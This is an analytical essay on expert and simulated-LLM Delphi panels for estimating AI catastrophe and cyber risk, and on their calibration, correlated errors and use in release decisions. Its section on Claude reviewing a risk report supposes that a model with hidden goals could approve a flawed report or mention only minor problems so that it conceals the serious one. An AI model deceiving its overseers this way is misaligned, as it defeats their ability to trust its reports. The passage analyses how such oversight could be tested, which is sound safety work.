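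The order of the list is uncertain. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" tied for first, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. The panel's average estimates of their chances of catastrophe were 21.5% (95% interval 16.9–26.4%) and 16.6% (12.0–21.6%). These intervals overlap a lot, and they show only how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion.

The data are public, so anyone can check how much the experts changed their judgements between rounds. Saeri and colleagues hope that repeated rounds remove disagreements caused only by misunderstood definitions, but some experts may have just followed the majority.

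Nobody can score a ranking for calibration, because it contains no probabilities to compare with what happens. The panel did also give probabilities, and in late 2030 somebody could count the catastrophes. That wouldn't settle much either, for several reasons:

- **The risks overlap.** A biological weapon designed with AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of getting through five years without any catastrophe would be about 11% at most. If they were all the same event under different names, it could be as high as 78%. A quiet five years would be a surprise in the first case and quite likely in the second.
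- **The thresholds aren't equivalent.** A loss of $100 billion divided by a million deaths is only $100,000 per death. An expert who was thinking about money could reasonably give a much higher probability than one who was thinking about lives.
- **Only one future will happen.** If governments adopt new safeguards, nobody will see the outcome of carrying on as before.
- **Some outcomes are matters of opinion.** People could argue for decades about whether a collapse of democratic norms had happened and whether AI was responsible.

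Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. The study is still useful for deciding which dangers deserve attention, but much less useful for a release review, because it doesn't show how much a particular model adds to those dangers.

### Language models as the experts

Since human experts are scarce, researchers have tried to simulate them. In Lorenz and Fritz's design, one language model plays five experts, each based on a written description. For cyberattacks, the experts include a defender who monitors networks, an analyst who takes malware apart and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert receives the same evidence and gives an estimate, a range and reasons. Another copy of the model acts as the organiser and summarises the answers without names. The simulated experts then revise their answers.

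Lorenz and Fritz first tested such panels on questions with known answers. They took the published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
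| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good results, and memory doesn't seem to explain them. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without any of this evidence, the errors were about three to four times as large. But the panels needed the names of the systems and benchmarks. Without them, their estimates correlated only weakly with the true scores on BountyBench and negatively on the other two. Much of the panels' skill therefore lies in knowing which systems are better than others and placing a system's score between those of similar systems.

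That is a different task from judging a new model that is stronger than all its predecessors. On CyberGym, the panels' largest deviation came when the hidden score was higher than every score they could see, which is usually the situation in a release review of a leading model.

The panels also estimated their own uncertainty poorly. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as proper confidence intervals, since nobody had asked the panels for a particular level of confidence, but "plausible" ranges that miss the true score up to 61% of the time are too narrow for most purposes. Human experts have much the same problem, so replacing them with language models wouldn't solve it.

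### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. In one, two groups of cybersecurity experts had estimated how much AI would help criminals develop malware. The two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5. The panel therefore looks like a fairly typical expert, though this comparison is generous because it uses the human group that the panel agreed with more closely.

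In the second study, the ransomware exercise, the simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on quantities. For the number of gangs with the strongest AI, the second-round medians were 27 from GPT-5.1, 30 from the human experts and 175 from Claude Opus 4.1. With everything else unchanged, 175 gangs would mean losses of $1.8 billion a year. The reasons from both simulated panels included the same limits on growth, such as police action and a crowded criminal market, so a reader couldn't have told from them which panel would give the higher number.

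The third study was the 2018 elicitation on ice sheets. For 2050, with strong warming, both simulated medians were about half the human median. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Even agreement would have been weak evidence, because the original results may have been in the models' training data and the human experts were overconfident on their calibration questions.

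Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts, but for eight of their nine scenarios they had no human estimates of AI's effect for comparison. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated panel's estimates also sometimes implied less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks. In the scenario about espionage by a leading state, they implied that current AI reduces the expected damage, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder a skilled team. The rest of the reduction was more of a statistical artifact. The simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which removed the rare, very large losses that had raised the average.

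### The outlier who was right

The most instructive failure was about the size of ransom payments. The instructions gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The human experts took the question to mean the size of the payment when a victim pays. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

In the Claude panel, the fifth simulated expert interpreted the question as intended and first estimated $575,000. The organiser then reported in a summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest. The simulated expert noted that its estimate was an outlier and cut it to $275,000. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the expert that interpreted the question as intended kept its estimate and suggested that the others had mixed up two quantities.

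Feedback rounds carry the same danger for people, and here it can be seen in the records. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Every starting estimate then fell within 6% of $550,000. With a human panel, they would have had to find the misunderstanding months later and persuade everyone to come back.

The five expert descriptions also added little variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, different simulated experts running on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same expert running on different models differed by 4.8. After the feedback round, experts running on the same model gave nearly identical estimates, differing by an average of 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4.

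### The case for and against simulated panels

The obvious argument for simulated panels is that they are fast and cheap. A three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Repeating the ransomware study with a simulated panel took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. A company could afford to run a simulated panel for every model and every scenario, and repeat it when new test results arrived.

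A better argument for simulated panels is that they could answer thousands of calibration questions, where human panels often answer only ten, and the company could discard a panel that did badly. Unlike a person, a simulated panel can also start again with no memory of its earlier answers, so a company could test for anchoring by giving it the same evidence with different draft ratings. The result would apply only to that language model, but it might show which parts of a draft are most likely to influence human readers.

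A simulated panel is easy to update, but it may overreact to new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT-5.1 panel a few years of new ice-sheet measurements, and its median forecast for 2300 under strong warming fell by a fifth. The measurements were all very close to the existing trend. That is some evidence against rapid melting, but the cut looks like an overreaction for a forecast nearly three centuries ahead. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the change was the right size.

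The main argument against simulated panels is that their errors are likely to be shared. If the errors of k experts all have the same variance and a correlation of r with one another, then

error variance of the average = error variance of one expert × (1/k + (1 − 1/k) × r)

If five experts' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging their estimates removes 80% of the error variance. If r is 0.8, averaging five experts removes only 16%, and averaging a thousand removes only 20%. Adding more simulated experts costs little, but it is nearly useless if they all run on the same model. Using models from several companies should help more, as the ransomware results suggest, although those models were trained on much of the same text.

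A simulated expert can draw only on what people had written before its training ended and on the evidence it is given. A human reviewer may have watched a test go wrong last week, or may know a criminal market from years of investigating it. If nobody has written about a danger, a simulated panel is unlikely to supply the missing observation. If the panel agrees with human experts because it was trained on their published opinions, the agreement adds no evidence.

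Simulated panels therefore seem better suited to preparing for a human panel than to replacing one. A company could use one to find ambiguous questions before taking up the experts' time. Finding the ambiguity in the ransom question would alone have been worth the $11 cost.

### Claude as a reviewer of Anthropic's risk report

Claude reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so a language model had a small part in judging risk. Claude critiqued an argument rather than giving estimates as a panel would, but the same problem is more serious here because Claude is the kind of system under review.

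Such a review can be useful because a model can compare every claim in a long document with the evidence cited for it, notice when two sections use a word differently, and repeat these checks on each new draft. People can check its objections without trusting it. If Claude objects that a conclusion is stronger than its evidence, whether the objection is right doesn't depend on who raised it.

Claude's approval is much less informative, because the report is partly about whether Claude models might have hidden goals. A model without such goals would probably approve a sound report, but a model with them would also have a reason to approve it. If both would do so 90% of the time, approval doesn't change the probability of hidden goals. A short list of objections isn't reassuring either, since a model trying to mislead readers could raise minor problems and leave out the serious one. Even an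 honest Claude might miss the same things as its developers, because they trained it and chose what it would read.

A company could measure how well such a reviewer finds ordinary mistakes by planting some. Murray and colleagues did this with a human expert who was checking the twelve probabilities in one of their models. They secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasons given, and the expert objected to all three. Three errors and one person don't prove much, but the same test on Claude could use hundreds of planted errors. It would show how many flaws Claude finds when it is trying, but not whether Claude would report a flaw it had a reason to hide. The company would therefore also want reviews from people and from other developers' models.

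### Use in release decisions

None of these panels appears to have informed a published release decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't rely on the ransomware estimates, the ranking of 24 risks or a simulated Delphi panel in the documents that explain their decisions. Claude's review comes closest, but it concerned a periodic risk report rather than a particular launch.

For now, these estimates probably shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model, because an estimate of yearly losses can change sixfold depending on which language model supplies one parameter. The methods could still be useful in a review well before the numbers are reliable. If reviewers had to write down how many attackers they expect, how often those attackers would try and how often they would succeed, they might find that they agree on the risk for incompatible reasons.
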